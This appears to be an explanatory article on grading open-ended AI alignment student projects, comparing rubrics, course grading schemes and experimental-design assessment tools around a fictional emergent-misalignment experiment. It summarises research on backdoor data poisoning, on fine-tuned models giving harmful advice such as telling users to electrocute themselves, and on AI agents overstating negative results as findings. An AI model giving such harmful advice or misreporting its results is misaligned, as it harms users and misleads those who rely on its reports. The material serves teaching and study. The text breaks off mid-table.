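# Grading open-ended alignment engineering projects: rubrics, write-ups, code review and oral checks

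## What is there to grade when a project has no correct answer?

An alignment engineering project is student work that builds or tests something relevant to whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. The student may fine-tune a language model, training an existing model further on a fairly small set of new examples. Other projects measure how often a model shows some behaviour, such as misleading its user, or examine the model's internals (the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for signs of what it represents. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025), a page of work from the university's AI safety course, shows some of the range. One group fine-tuned 175 copies of an open model to measure how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. Another reproduced a published result in which models detect and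 name concepts that researchers have injected into their internals. The small model in that project succeeded 20% of the time, and the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Most programming exercises are easier to mark. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), graduate students added a feature to a sports web application, and 13 automated tests checked whether the new form elements appeared and behaved correctly and whether the application saved the data. Tests like these rely on a reference solution, a known correct answer that a grader or a script can use to mark submissions. The backdoor project had no such answer in advance. The students who ran it put the threshold at about 3.6% poisoned data, but they found that near the threshold identical training data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others. A grader who repeated their work could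 therefore get a different result even if nobody had made a mistake.

A test script can still check that the code runs or that a percentage in the report matches the saved data, but it cannot determine whether the experiment was a sensible way to answer the question or whether the conclusion follows from the results.

### The example project

The example project used from here on is fictional, but it concerns a real effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data produces broadly bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect more strictly. Fine-tuning must cause the increase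 in misaligned behaviour, the increase must appear on questions and in content outside the subject of the training data, and it must reflect changed behaviour rather than lost ability. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore does not qualify if it simply gives more bad medical advice, or if its answers have turned into nonsense.

Researchers usually measure the effect with a second language model, the judge, which scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

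Two students fine-tune a small model, whose weights anyone can download, on harmful medical advice. They fine-tune a second copy on the same advice plus harmless examples, which they expect to lower the rate of misaligned answers to general questions. They train each model once, collect 200 answers from each and have a judge model score them. The first model gives 40 misaligned answers (20%) and the second gives 34 (17%), a gap small enough for chance to explain. The topic is realistic for a course, since Harvard set a replication of a variant of emergent misalignment as entry homework, according to Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*.

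*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar comparison, which might seem to provide a reference solution. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on harmful medical advice, 19.75% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 5% of benign data reduced the rate to 4.42%. By comparison, the students' drop from 20% to 17% looks like a failed experiment.

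But the published figure is a poor answer key. Each of those rates comes from a single training run, and the starting rate depended strongly on the subject of the training data. The same model gave only about 4% misaligned answers after training on insecure code with no benign data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in only 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a training run). Domingues and colleagues point out that rates also vary with the judge, the score thresholds and the choice of questions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers then found that differences in the length of the training responses largely explained the recovery. Even a large drop would need careful interpretation, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in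 *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that mixing in benign data can leave misbehaviour that appears only when a question resembles the training data.

The 17% could mean that benign data has little or no effect on this model, that a bug kept the benign examples out of the training file, or that the judge reacted to some surface feature of the answers. A grader who took off marks because 17% differs from 4.42% would be penalising the students for whichever of these happened, and would learn very little about how well they had worked.

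### What a grader can observe

The result is only one part of what students submit. The other parts are better evidence of skill, though each relates to a different skill and none is conclusive.

| What the grader sees | In the example project | Skill it is evidence for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The question, the two models to compare and the plan for 200 answers each | Turning a broad worry into a testable question with a fair comparison | Whether the students can carry the plan out |
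| Code | Scripts that mix the data, train the models and score the answers | Building the experiment that the proposal describes | Who or what wrote it, and whether the students follow it |
| Logs | Dated records of each run, its settings, and every answer with its score | Checking that runs did what they should, and keeping the ones that failed | Why the students made their choices |
| Write-up | The claim about benign data, the two rates and the limits of the study | Drawing a conclusion no stronger than the data allow | Whether the reasoning is the students' own |
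| Conversation | Replies to questions such as what the rates would look like if the benign data had never loaded | Understanding of the experiment and its weak points | How far nerves or poor recall affected the replies |

These items are more useful together than separately. Suppose the students report that they added benign examples to the harmful ones, but the log shows the same number of training examples for both models. Then the benign data never reached the second model, and the 17% is another measurement of the condition that gave 20%. The code might look right on a quick reading because it has a function for mixing the data, even though a wrong file path made it load an empty file. The percentages in the write-up would be the same whether or not anyone had noticed the fault. Students who found it, reported it and explained how it affected their conclusion would have shown experimental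 skill, even if they had no time to retrain the model. If they had instead concluded that benign data makes little difference, they would have made a claim that their experiment never tested.

Computing teachers already compare kinds of evidence in this way. In *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on an assessment workshop, participants described comparing a student's spoken explanation with the submitted code. They said that a student with incomplete code who hasn't noticed the gaps in their own understanding looks quite different from one with flawless code who can't say what a variable is. This is the teachers' experience, not a controlled comparison, but it explains why a grader would want more than one item from the table.

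### Why finished work is weak evidence of understanding

Of the five items, only a live conversation is hard to hand over to an AI agent, a language model that runs code and works through a task by itself. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figure from another outlet, reports that the newest models had reached about a working week by November. That is long enough to cover much of a course project, but METR's original tasks were all ones that a script can score, a limit that METR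 acknowledges and that Witkin criticises in *Against the METR graph*. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that a script cannot score, giving agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. The original authors scored those papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One fault also matters for the example project, which is that the agents presented negative results as substantive findings when the experiments were too small to support them. This is early evidence, since there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also applied the standard of a leading conference,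 so the rejections do not show that an agent's report would fail a course. The engineering result matters more for a grader, because working code and a complete set of runs no longer show that a student could have produced them.

### Validity and reliability

In education, validity is the degree to which a mark reflects the skill the grader wants to measure. If a grader wants to know whether students understand their experiment but bases the mark mostly on whether the code runs, the mark has low validity, however careful the grading.

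The evidence that students can produce good code without understanding it comes from computing education. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, students using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished faster and passed more tests but scored no better on questions about the code they had just changed. The study had only 15 students, most with very high grades, and all did the unaided task first, so it cannot rule out a modest change in understanding. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) examined 247 students in an operating systems course that allowed AI assistance. Their automated test scores were so close to the maximum that they were almost useless for telling students apart. Code quality had no detectable correlation (−0.07) with how well students answered questions about their code in a typed dialogue, though dialogue scores did rise with students' average grades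 across the degree (a correlation of 0.42). An AI system conducted and scored the dialogues, and the researchers did not check its marks against human examiners' marks.

The problem predates AI assistants. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their code. Some teachers have already shifted most of the grade away from submitted code. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) describes a course in which code counts for 15–20% of the grade and weekly meetings count for most of the rest.

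None of these studies covered alignment projects. Their students wrote programs that could be tested for correctness, and they answered questions about how the code worked. The warning about code probably applies to alignment projects too, since a student can submit a working fine-tuning script without understanding it just as easily as a working web form. The studies don't show whether students who can explain a script also tend to be able to design a good experiment.

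Moving marks away from the code raises a second difficulty, because people don't always give the same submission the same mark, as a test script does. The degree to which different graders agree is called inter-rater reliability. The usual tool for improving it is a rubric, a list of criteria, each with written descriptions of what earns each level of marks. Qiao and colleagues used a small one for the single open question in their comprehension test. An answer earned three points if it addressed every part of the question correctly, two if it had the main idea but missed a minor detail or lacked clarity, one if it showed some relevant knowledge but was seriously incomplete or wrong, and none if it was off topic, entirely wrong or blank. Two of the researchers scored the answers independently and agreed closely, at 0.95 and 0.86 for the two conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement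 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

That was a short answer about three functions in one file. Agreement on whole pieces of research is much worse, even among specialists. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Graders of course projects may well agree more often, because the projects are smaller and the graders can share a rubric, but they have to make the same sort of judgement.

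A rubric helps most where it ties the judgement to something the grader can look up. For the example project, one criterion might be whether the students checked that the benign data reached the second model. Students would get full marks if they describe the check in the write-up and their log confirms it, half marks if only the log shows it, and nothing if the grader has no way to tell. Two graders reading the same log should mostly agree on the mark. They would agree less often on a criterion such as "shows good scientific judgement", although that is closer to what the course is meant to assess.

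## What do AI safety courses ask for, and how do they mark it?

Starting open-ended work from a published result can make it easier to mark. Harvard did this at almost every stage of CS 2881R, a graduate course on AI safety that Boaz Barak first taught in autumn 2025. To apply, students had to replicate the emergent misalignment result, and Barak's announcement of the course on Windows on Theory offered them up to $40 towards computing costs. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, reports that 274 people filled in the interest form. The staff admitted about 70 students based on their homework, interest and background.

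For the midterm, groups replicated one of five staff-suggested papers and added a small twist. They might reword the prompts to see whether the result changed, or test it on another model or dataset. The example project would suit this assignment because its first model is the replication and adding the benign data is the twist.

Students could choose between a self-contained and an open-ended final project. The self-contained project was a longer version of the midterm, in which students again recreated a known result with small changes. The open-ended project was for students who wanted to begin a longer piece of research, and the staff put more weight on the thinking around the experiment. They looked for a meaningful theory of change (an account of how the work could help make AI safer), well-planned evaluations and a proper literature review. A grader can judge all of these without knowing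 the experiment's results.

The two kinds of project overlapped. Rinberg counts a project on AI-induced psychosis, in which chatbots reinforce users' delusions, as open-ended, but it was also a replication with a twist, on a larger scale. According to its abstract in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), the group reproduced an existing evaluation on four leading models and then tested three ways of reducing the problem. The best one cut the confirmation of delusions by 47%.

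Both kinds of project ended in a paper of 5 to 10 pages, in the style of a NeurIPS submission, and a printed poster. Most students worked in groups of two to four. About two weeks after the assignment came out, they had to meet a teaching assistant and write a one-page proposal, shared with the whole class. Few seemed to read one another's proposals, and Rinberg thinks they were valuable mostly because they made students write something down. He thinks the meetings were more valuable. He kept them to about 30 minutes, but students had to come prepared, and an assistant who knew the field could quickly tell how a project was going.

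Rinberg acknowledges that grading this work is hard. The staff didn't always have a rubric ready when they set an assignment, and he advises future courses to share rubrics early. He thinks the scheme worked because the students wanted to learn and interpreted vague guidance charitably, and he doubts it would have worked as well in an undergraduate course. By his own count, though, about half the students were experienced undergraduates. The entry homework may have mattered more than degree level, since it selected people willing to run an experiment in the summer for no credit. A course that takes everyone who enrols would probably have more arguments about unclear criteria.

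These students noticed the gaps in the marking scheme. In Harvard's official course evaluation (2025), they rated the assignments 4.19 out of 5 on average, well above the department's 3.79, but the feedback on their work only 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68. Nine of the 32 students who rated the feedback called it fair or unsatisfactory. One wrote that their group hadn't known how closely the midterm had to reproduce the original results, and had asked the staff for clarification only near the deadline. It is unclear whether the staff have since revised the scheme, because in April 2026 the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), still listed only the autumn 2025 edition.

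### Is a replication easy to verify?

Rinberg argues that staff want work that is "hard to do and easy to verify", and that replicating a paper's headline figure comes fairly close. Both parts of this argument need some qualification.

Checking a replication is easy only when staff and students agree on what counts as a match. The first model in the example project would pass any reasonable test, since its rate of misaligned answers almost equals the rate Kaczér and colleagues published. If the students had chosen the benign-data result as their headline figure, they would fail the same test, with 17% against a published 4.42%, and the grader would again be using a published number as an answer key.

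Some courses still grade students on whether their replication matches the original paper. *CS 221M Final Project Description*, from a course on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour), lists replicating a key figure as a criterion. It puts more emphasis on readability, meaning whether another student could get the gist of the paper from the code and explanation. Students who also do independent research earn marks for presenting the goal and current results clearly, whether or not the work is complete. This clarity criterion is simple to apply and protects students whose research is unfinished, but a clear account of a badly designed experiment could score well.

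*Rubric for Reproducibility Projects*, from a course in natural language processing, gives students points for stating which claims they tested, reporting the results of every test and explaining how their numbers compare with the original ones, but none for getting the same numbers. A grader can check most of the other criteria directly, such as whether the code comes with a training command (two points off if not) or whether the report gives both the estimated and the actual computing costs. Under this rubric, the students who got 17% instead of 4.42% would lose no points for the mismatch, but they would have to discuss it and suggest experiments that might explain it.

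The same rubric lists 120 points but caps the mark at 100. Up to 20 points are for extending the work with experiments beyond the original paper, and another 5 are open only to students whose computing needs exceeded their estimate. A group that replicated a paper flawlessly and added nothing would therefore score 95 or 100. The extension can make up for points lost elsewhere, whereas at Harvard it was required. *Group Research Project*, from a course on neural networks, also requires a small extension. Students reproduce one main table or figure and add at least one ablation, which means removing or changing a single component to see what difference it makes.

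The other half of Rinberg's phrase, "hard to do", has quickly become less true. Harvard encouraged students to use generative AI in their projects and raised its expectations to match. Rinberg thought that requiring a meaningful spin-off stopped students from simply running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a paper's existing code, but that AI tools might eventually make the spin-off too easy as well. Kirgis and colleagues' results with AI agents make a recreated figure weaker evidence of a student's own engineering. The choice of spin-off may still show something about the student's judgement, but only if the student made that choice.

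Twists are also harder to check than replications, because there is usually no published figure to compare them with. *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, describes a project from the final week of ARENA, a training programme for alignment research engineers, in which a group replicated emergent misalignment and then tried to reverse it. A reader objected that the last round of fine-tuning might have worked only by making the model forget its earlier training, and that the group should have compared it with fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to AI. A grader could confirm the replication from the misalignment rates, but would have to think through the experiment, much as the reader did, to notice the missing comparison.

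### How university courses divide the marks

Harvard's syllabus left the assignments and other requirements for the staff to determine later and gave no grading weights. Four other university courses have published at least some of these details. Princeton's COS 598A (2025) is an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment, and UC San Diego's DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (2025) combines weekly homework with a project. Stanford's CS 120 (2024) is an introduction to AI safety in which the final project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate course at a private university in Japan.

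| Course | Project work | Share of the grade | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Midterm replication; one-page proposal; paper of 5–10 pages; poster | Left open in the syllabus | Attendance and reading |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Proposal of 3–4 pages; presentation; paper | 10%; 15%; 25% | Debates about papers 35%; participation 15% |
| Stanford, CS 120 | Final project | One third | Two peer reviews 10%; weekly quizzes; attendance |
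| UC San Diego, DSC 291 | Two-page proposal; five-minute progress check; 15-minute talk; report | 25% in all | Homework 40%; closed-book quiz 25%; reading log 5%; participation 5% |
| Tan and colleagues, Japan | Midterm presentation; final presentation and report | 30%; 50% | Attendance 20% |

These schemes come from AI safety courses, so readers don't have to generalize from another field. They are evidence of what staff ask for, but a published weight is no evidence that the mark has high validity or that two graders would agree on it.

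Princeton's scheme is the clearest example of giving marks for a plan. The proposal was worth a fifth of the project marks and was due on 7 March, about two months before the final paper on 6 May. Students wrote it as a short grant application. It had to explain why the problem matters and what others have done about it, state the hypothesis, and outline the data, models and metrics. Students also described any pilot work and the choices and obstacles still ahead. For the example project, they would have had to state in advance how big a drop from 20% they expected and how they would measure it. A grader could then have asked whether 200 answers from one training run per model would be enough to detect that drop.

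The same course holds debates in which students practise asking such questions about other people's work. A presenter summarises a paper, two proponents defend it and two critics attack it. The staff require the critics to be precise, so a critic who finds the experiments unconvincing must say which experiment is missing. The audience scores the paper before and after the debate, on a scale like those used by conference reviewers. The debates count for 35% of the grade, more than the final paper.

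Stanford's peer reviews have a similar purpose. A tenth of the grade depends on the quality of two reviews, so a student whose experiment failed can still earn marks for spotting the weaknesses in someone else's. Reviewing is also a skill that the final project may not show, particularly if the project is a literature review.

At UC San Diego, the project and a closed-book quiz each count for 25% of the grade. Students do the weekly homework in groups of four and present the projects in teams, so the quiz is by far the largest part of the grade that a student certainly earns alone. It partly addresses the worry that finished work is weak evidence of understanding. But the quiz covers the course material, and a student could do well on it without being able to explain any of the choices in their team's experiment. The only time scheduled for asking about those choices is the five minutes of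 questions after each team's talk.

The Japanese course had no experiments or programming. Its 35 students worked in seven groups, and for the final project each group planned an evaluation of an AI risk, explaining who could be harmed, how to test for the problem, what would count as success and why the proposed remedy made sense. The staff graded the clarity of the risk analysis, the suitability of the evaluation methods, the quality of evidence and argument, and how well the group communicated. Students can't lose marks for an unlucky training run under a scheme like this, but it also doesn't test whether they would notice a bug such as benign data never loading.

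Tan and colleagues report that 84% of the 19 students who answered a survey were satisfied with the course, and that one project became a workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Neither result is much evidence about the marking. They acknowledge having no blind, rubric-based assessment of the final reports and plan to add a rubric-based review.

Some courses base the whole grade on a final project. The Fields Academy in Toronto does this in its 2026–27 course on the mathematics of AI safety, which lists Barak's lecture notes among its suggested reading. With no quiz, homework or peer review marks to balance the project mark, any weakness in how staff mark the project directly affects the final grade.

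Students can see from the weights where to spend their time, but not what separates good work from adequate work. The Stanford and UC San Diego course pages give weights without describing levels of project quality. Princeton lists what a proposal must contain and has separate guidelines for the presentation and paper. Tan and colleagues list four headings without explaining what earns each mark. Harvard had a grading rubric for each project, although Rinberg's description of the open-ended projects gives only headings. *Rubric for Reproducibility Projects* is more specific. It gives points for each item and deducts them for omissions, but it mostly describes what must be present, and less often how good it must be. Other published schemes deal specifically with the written report, including the rubric for Stanford's AA228V and the research task Neel Nanda sets for applicants to his mentoring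 programme.

A heading leaves a lot to the grader's judgement, so two graders can apply it correctly and still give different marks. Under "suitability of the evaluation methods", one grader might approve of the example project's 200 answers per model and standard judge, while another might mark the project down heavily because each model was trained only once.

### BlueDot's three scales

BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety, did publish a description of every level on its scales. *AI alignment project evaluation criteria* (Jones, 2024) sets out three scales for a panel of expert judges to use on projects of about 20 hours. BlueDot Impact used the scores, together with some more subjective judgement, to award prizes rather than a course grade.

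| Level | Clarity | Relevance to the safety of advanced AI | Quality of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main points are unclear | Mostly unrelated | Rushed, or without the depth or rigour expected of 20 hours' work |
| 2 | Either a clear question or a clear presentation | Some relevance, but generic or only about current systems | Reasonable effort and understanding, but lacking novelty or depth |
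| 3 | Both a clear question and a clear presentation | Clearly about preventing catastrophic harm from highly capable systems | A new approach or insight, even a modest one |
| 4 | Also easy to read throughout | Also explains that relevance explicitly | Also impressive, perhaps with concrete next steps |
| 5 | Also has something special about the presentation | Also fills a gap in existing work or has a strong theory of change; this can include negative results | So good that a reader would send it to people in the field or want to work with its author |

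The example project would probably score well on clarity because it has a definite question and two numbers that anyone can compare. A readable write-up would reach level 3 or 4.

The relevance score depends on how the students present the work. If they discuss only the small model they trained, a judge could reasonably stop at level 2. If they explain why developers of much more capable systems need to know whether benign data prevents emergent misalignment, they could reach level 4, and convincingly identifying a gap in existing work would take them to level 5. The 17% need not rule out level 5, because Jones gives negative results as an example there. In his example, though, the students tried a safety method and can explain why it didn't work, whereas these students don't yet know what caused their small difference.

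On the quality scale, the same project would probably stay at level 2. Level 3 requires a new approach or insight, and Kaczér and colleagues had already tested the same remedy. Failing to reproduce a published benefit would arguably be new information, but one training run per model isn't enough to show that the students did fail to reproduce it. Level 2 therefore seems about right, though not for the reason in the scale's description. The description faults work for lacking novelty or depth, while this project's weakness is that the experiment is too small to support a conclusion either way.

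Suppose the students now spend their remaining hours checking the training file, retraining both models with five different seeds and confirming that the benefit is tiny. This would be much better research. It might earn level 3 from a judge who counts a solid failure to replicate as a new insight, but level 2 from a judge who sees a less interesting answer to an old question. Rigour is named only in the description of level 1, where a lack of it lowers the mark. The descriptions of the higher levels don't mention controls, repeated runs or conclusions that fit the data. The top two levels depend largely on how impressed the judge is, and a surprising result can be very impressive even when the experiment is faulty.

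BlueDot's advice to students was more favourable to null results than this scale. Jones (2024), in *Submitting your AI alignment project*, told participants that negative results are also good to publish, and the project guidance said that students who hit an obstacle late on could still produce something useful by analysing why the task was harder than it looked. The prize criteria put more emphasis on discovery. In December 2024, Jones (2024), in *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories*, announced a £200 award for technical research that advances understanding, introduces new approaches or gives significant insight into existing problems. A careful null result can advance understanding, but it competes with projects whose contribution is easier to see.

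The three scales no longer appear in BlueDot's public course material. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* lists no marking criteria. Participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code, and meet for an hour each week with about eight peers and an expert who can question their approach. They finish by publishing a blog post and a thread on X, and BlueDot features the best projects on its website. Some of these are also presented at BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, where participants give talks of two or three minutes and then answer questions in small groups.

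The nearest thing to a formal test is a funding application made before the work is done. In *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, the organisation asks applicants for computing money to explain briefly how their project relates to AI safety, which experiments they would run first and roughly what those would cost. The application carries no marks, but the two students in the example project might gain more from its questions than from a score at the end, because someone could ask them in the first week what a second and third training run would cost, while they still had time to do them.

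## How can a rubric judge the design of an experiment?

With a holistic rubric, the grader reads the whole project and picks the single level that fits it best, while with an analytic rubric, the grader marks each criterion separately and then combines the marks. BlueDot's prize criteria mixed the two, with three separate scales but a holistic judgement on the one for quality.

A holistic mark is quick, and it lets a grader judge the experiment as a whole and mark it down for a single flaw that ruins it. But two graders can give the same mark for different reasons, and the students won't know what to fix. An analytic rubric shows where a design lost marks, but a design can earn most of the marks for having the right parts even if those parts together don't answer the research question.

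Either kind depends on level descriptions that name something a grader can point to in the work. The lowest level of one scale in the book *Thinking and Writing in College* is "Student designs a poor experiment", which doesn't help a grader decide whether the experiment is poor. The top level of the book's scale for controlling variables is much better, because it requires a written statement that shows the student controlling variables both experimentally and by randomization. The grader can underline that statement or note that it is missing.

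Researchers have developed and tested several rubrics for experimental design, mostly in biology and chemistry. None of the studies below involved experiments on language models, but many of the faults they describe have close equivalents in such experiments.

### Finding the faults in a plan

The Rubric for Experimental Design (RED) lists the mistakes that biology students make when they design experiments. To build it, Dasgupta and colleagues first reviewed research on students from elementary school to university (*Development and Validation of a Rubric for Diagnosing Students' Experimental Design Knowledge*, 2014). They counted a difficulty as established if at least three studies had found it, in two or more populations, and it was reasonably common and not just a product of one test. They then analysed more than 1,100 answers from first-year biology students at an American university,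 who had planned experiments for three published tasks: growing tiger shrimp with different nutrients and salt levels, testing a blood pressure drug, and finding out which pesticide granules birds avoid.

The mistakes fell into five areas, which Purdue University's *Sample training material for RED* illustrates with students' answers to the drug task. Each area has a counterpart in a fine-tuning experiment.

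| Area of difficulty | Fault in the drug task | Similar fault in a model experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The experimental subject | Choosing patients by age and pregnancy, with no mention of high blood pressure | Testing a remedy for misalignment on a model that isn't misaligned |
| Manipulated variables | Giving the drug to younger, healthier people and using older people as the control group | Changing the training settings as well as the training data |
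| Measurement of outcomes | Measuring how the blood clots when the drug should lower blood pressure | Scoring politeness when the question is about misalignment |
| Accounting for variability | Treating replication as something other people might do later | Training each model once and leaving repeats to future work |
| Scope of inference | Testing only people under 35 and applying the result to all patients | Testing one small model and drawing conclusions about language models in general |

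The shrimp task is especially useful for thinking about variability. Each tank of shrimp gets one combination of salt and nutrients. A student the researchers call Anna planned two tanks for each combination. Another, Beth, assigned shrimp to tanks at random but planned only one tank for each combination. If one of Beth's tanks were slightly warmer than the others, every shrimp in it would be affected, and adding more shrimp to that tank wouldn't correct for that. The 200 answers from each model in the example project are like 200 shrimp from one tank. More answers would give a better estimate of that model's misalignment rate, but not of how much the rate would change if the students trained the model again with another seed.

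To test RED, Dasgupta and colleagues had two raters practise until they agreed completely, then code 30 answers independently. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.9. For each of three tasks, the researchers also compared a random sample of 40 answers from the start of the course with 40 from the end. Students were better at manipulating variables at the end on all three tasks, but more than half still had difficulty with it, and few handled scope of inference correctly. The before and after answers came from different year groups, so the comparison is better evidence that RED can detect differences than that the course caused them.

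RED was not designed for grading, and its all-or-none scoring would cause problems for a grader who used it unchanged. One fault anywhere in an area counts as a difficulty with the whole area. The example project would fail on variability because it used a single training run per model, just as it would if the students had collected only five answers. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that instructors might give partial credit instead.

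Faults in one area also tend to cause faults in another. Beth correctly recognised that an experiment on one species gives little information about other shrimp, but the researchers still recorded a difficulty with scope of inference because her design had no repeat tanks and no clear measure, so it couldn't support a causal claim. This makes sense in a diagnosis, but in a course grade Beth would lose marks twice for the same missing tanks. A grader can avoid this by counting each fault under only one criterion and judging the conclusion by whether it fits the experiment the students ran.

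The study also had a code worth copying, "lack of evidence", which raters used for answers that said too little about an area to show either understanding or a mistake. Similarly, if a write-up doesn't give the training settings, the grader cannot conclude that the settings differed and should check the log before deciding. Students accounted for variability slightly more often in the drug task, which the researchers attributed to the task asking specifically about ways of dealing with variability. A course that wants to give marks for repeated training runs should therefore ask about them in the assignment, because otherwise the mark partly reflects whether students guessed what the grader wanted.

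### Checking that the parts fit together

The simplest way to score a design is to count the elements it includes. *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* describes the use of one such tool, the Experimental Design Ability Test. In that study, 1,187 students planned an experiment for a given scenario before and after their courses, and two faculty members from other institutions recorded whether each of ten design elements was present, giving a score from zero to ten. This method is easy to apply to a large class, but it can miss a mismatch between elements.

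Suppose the students in the example project propose to test whether benign data reduces misaligned answers to general questions. They describe two models, a judge, 200 answers from each model and a sensible set of controls. But every question on their test list is about medicine, the subject of the training data. Each part is present and looks reasonable on its own, but the experiment can't answer their research question, because emergent misalignment has to show up outside that subject.

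Killpack and Fulmer (2018) addressed this problem in *Development of a Tool to Assess Interrelated Experimental Design in Introductory Biology*. Their tool, TIED, also uses checklists, one for each of five components of a design, but a response satisfies every item only if the student has aligned the components with one another. They report excellent agreement between raters, and few students scored at the very top or bottom. Total scores rose significantly over a semester, as did scores for data collection and observations. Killpack, Fulmer and colleagues (2020) later redesigned a biology lab course to give students practice in experimental design, data analysis and scientific writing, and found significantly higher gains on TIED.

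Scores that rise after relevant teaching are some evidence that a rubric is valid, but they don't show that a student who aligns a design well on paper would notice a broken data file halfway through a real experiment.

The idea transfers easily to model experiments because it mostly affects how a grader words the criteria. The criterion "has test questions" becomes "the test questions are outside the subject of the training data", and "has a control" becomes "the control differs from the treated model only in the thing the question asks about". The grader then has to read two parts of the proposal together, which would reveal the mismatch in the medical questions.

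### Scoring students on their own research

A student can plan a sound experiment on shrimp without understanding the project they have just spent a month on. The Berkeley Undergraduate Research Evaluation Tools (BURET) ask students about their own research. *Measuring integrated understanding of undergraduate chemistry research experiences* (Helix, Coté and colleagues) describes two versions. In the written version, students explain a piece of data analysis and say what they would do with another month or two, and with another year. In the other, they present a poster and then answer a fixed set of questions from an interviewer, who asks why they used a central technique rather than an alternative, what its limitations are and how confident they are in their conclusions.

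The researchers scored six items in the written reflections and 11 in the poster interviews, each from 0 to 5. A 2 generally meant a correct but isolated statement, and a 4 meant a clear link between that statement and scientific content or the research itself. When asked about limitations, one student said that badly prepared reference samples would spoil the data, and scored 2. Another student, who was using saline solution to study a material for artificial joints, explained that the solution matched the body's salt concentration but not the chemistry of joint fluid, and scored 4.

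The same distinction applies to a model experiment. "The judge might be inaccurate" is true of nearly any project that uses a judge. A limitation specific to this project, which also suggests something to check, is "The benign examples have short answers, so the mixed model may have learned to answer briefly, and the judge may score brief answers as safer."

Helix and colleagues recruited 70 students from Berkeley's College of Chemistry and 19 from other science and engineering fields. They mainly compared students by research experience rather than by field. Students with at least two previous semesters of research scored higher overall than those with one or none, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 on the written reflections and 3.3 against 2.7 on the poster interviews. Both differences were statistically significant. The results were less encouraging for the poster items closest to experimental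 design.

| Poster item, scored 0–5 | 0–1 previous semesters | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a design choice | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Limitations of the choice | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Comparison with alternatives | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Sources of error and uncertainty | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Next steps | 3.1 | 3.2 |

None of the five differences was statistically significant, although only 55 interviews were complete enough to analyse. The experienced students stood out more clearly for knowing the scientific context, citing earlier work, bringing in extra subject knowledge and giving reasons for more of their design choices. So BURET detects research experience, but there is weaker evidence that it detects skill at criticising an experiment, which a grader of alignment projects would most like to measure. The groups also differed in where they did their research. Most of the novices were taking research-based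 courses, while most of the experienced students worked in faculty laboratories, and on the written version the type of placement predicted scores better than the number of semesters did.

Another obstacle to using BURET for grades is that its raters scored how well students connected ideas and deliberately did not assess whether the ideas were correct. To score a 3 on a design choice, a student only needs to give a reason that sounds reasonable. A fluent student could do well with a false account of what their code does, so graders would need to check the answers against the code and logs.

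BURET shows the value of asking students directly. Among students who did both versions, 85% scored higher on the poster than in writing. The poster sessions ran to about 1,700 words, against 250 for the written reflections, and the interviewer's questions drew out details that students had left out of their writing. If a write-up never mentions the judge's weaknesses, the students may not have thought of any, or they may not have known they should include them.

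Agreement between raters was 0.73 for the written version and 0.65 for the posters. *A course-based undergraduate research experience examining neurodegeneration in Drosophila melanogaster* reports 0.71 for a rubric applied to final lab reports in a course on fruit flies. All three figures are below RED's 0.9. The studies didn't all calculate agreement the same way, but agreement should drop somewhat when raters move from short answers about one set task to longer accounts of research.

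### Criteria for experiments on language models

Six criteria, adapted to projects in which students train or test a model, cover most of what these instruments assess. The example project, as the students first ran it, would score well on some and badly on others.

| Criterion | What the grader can point to | The example project |
|---|---|---|
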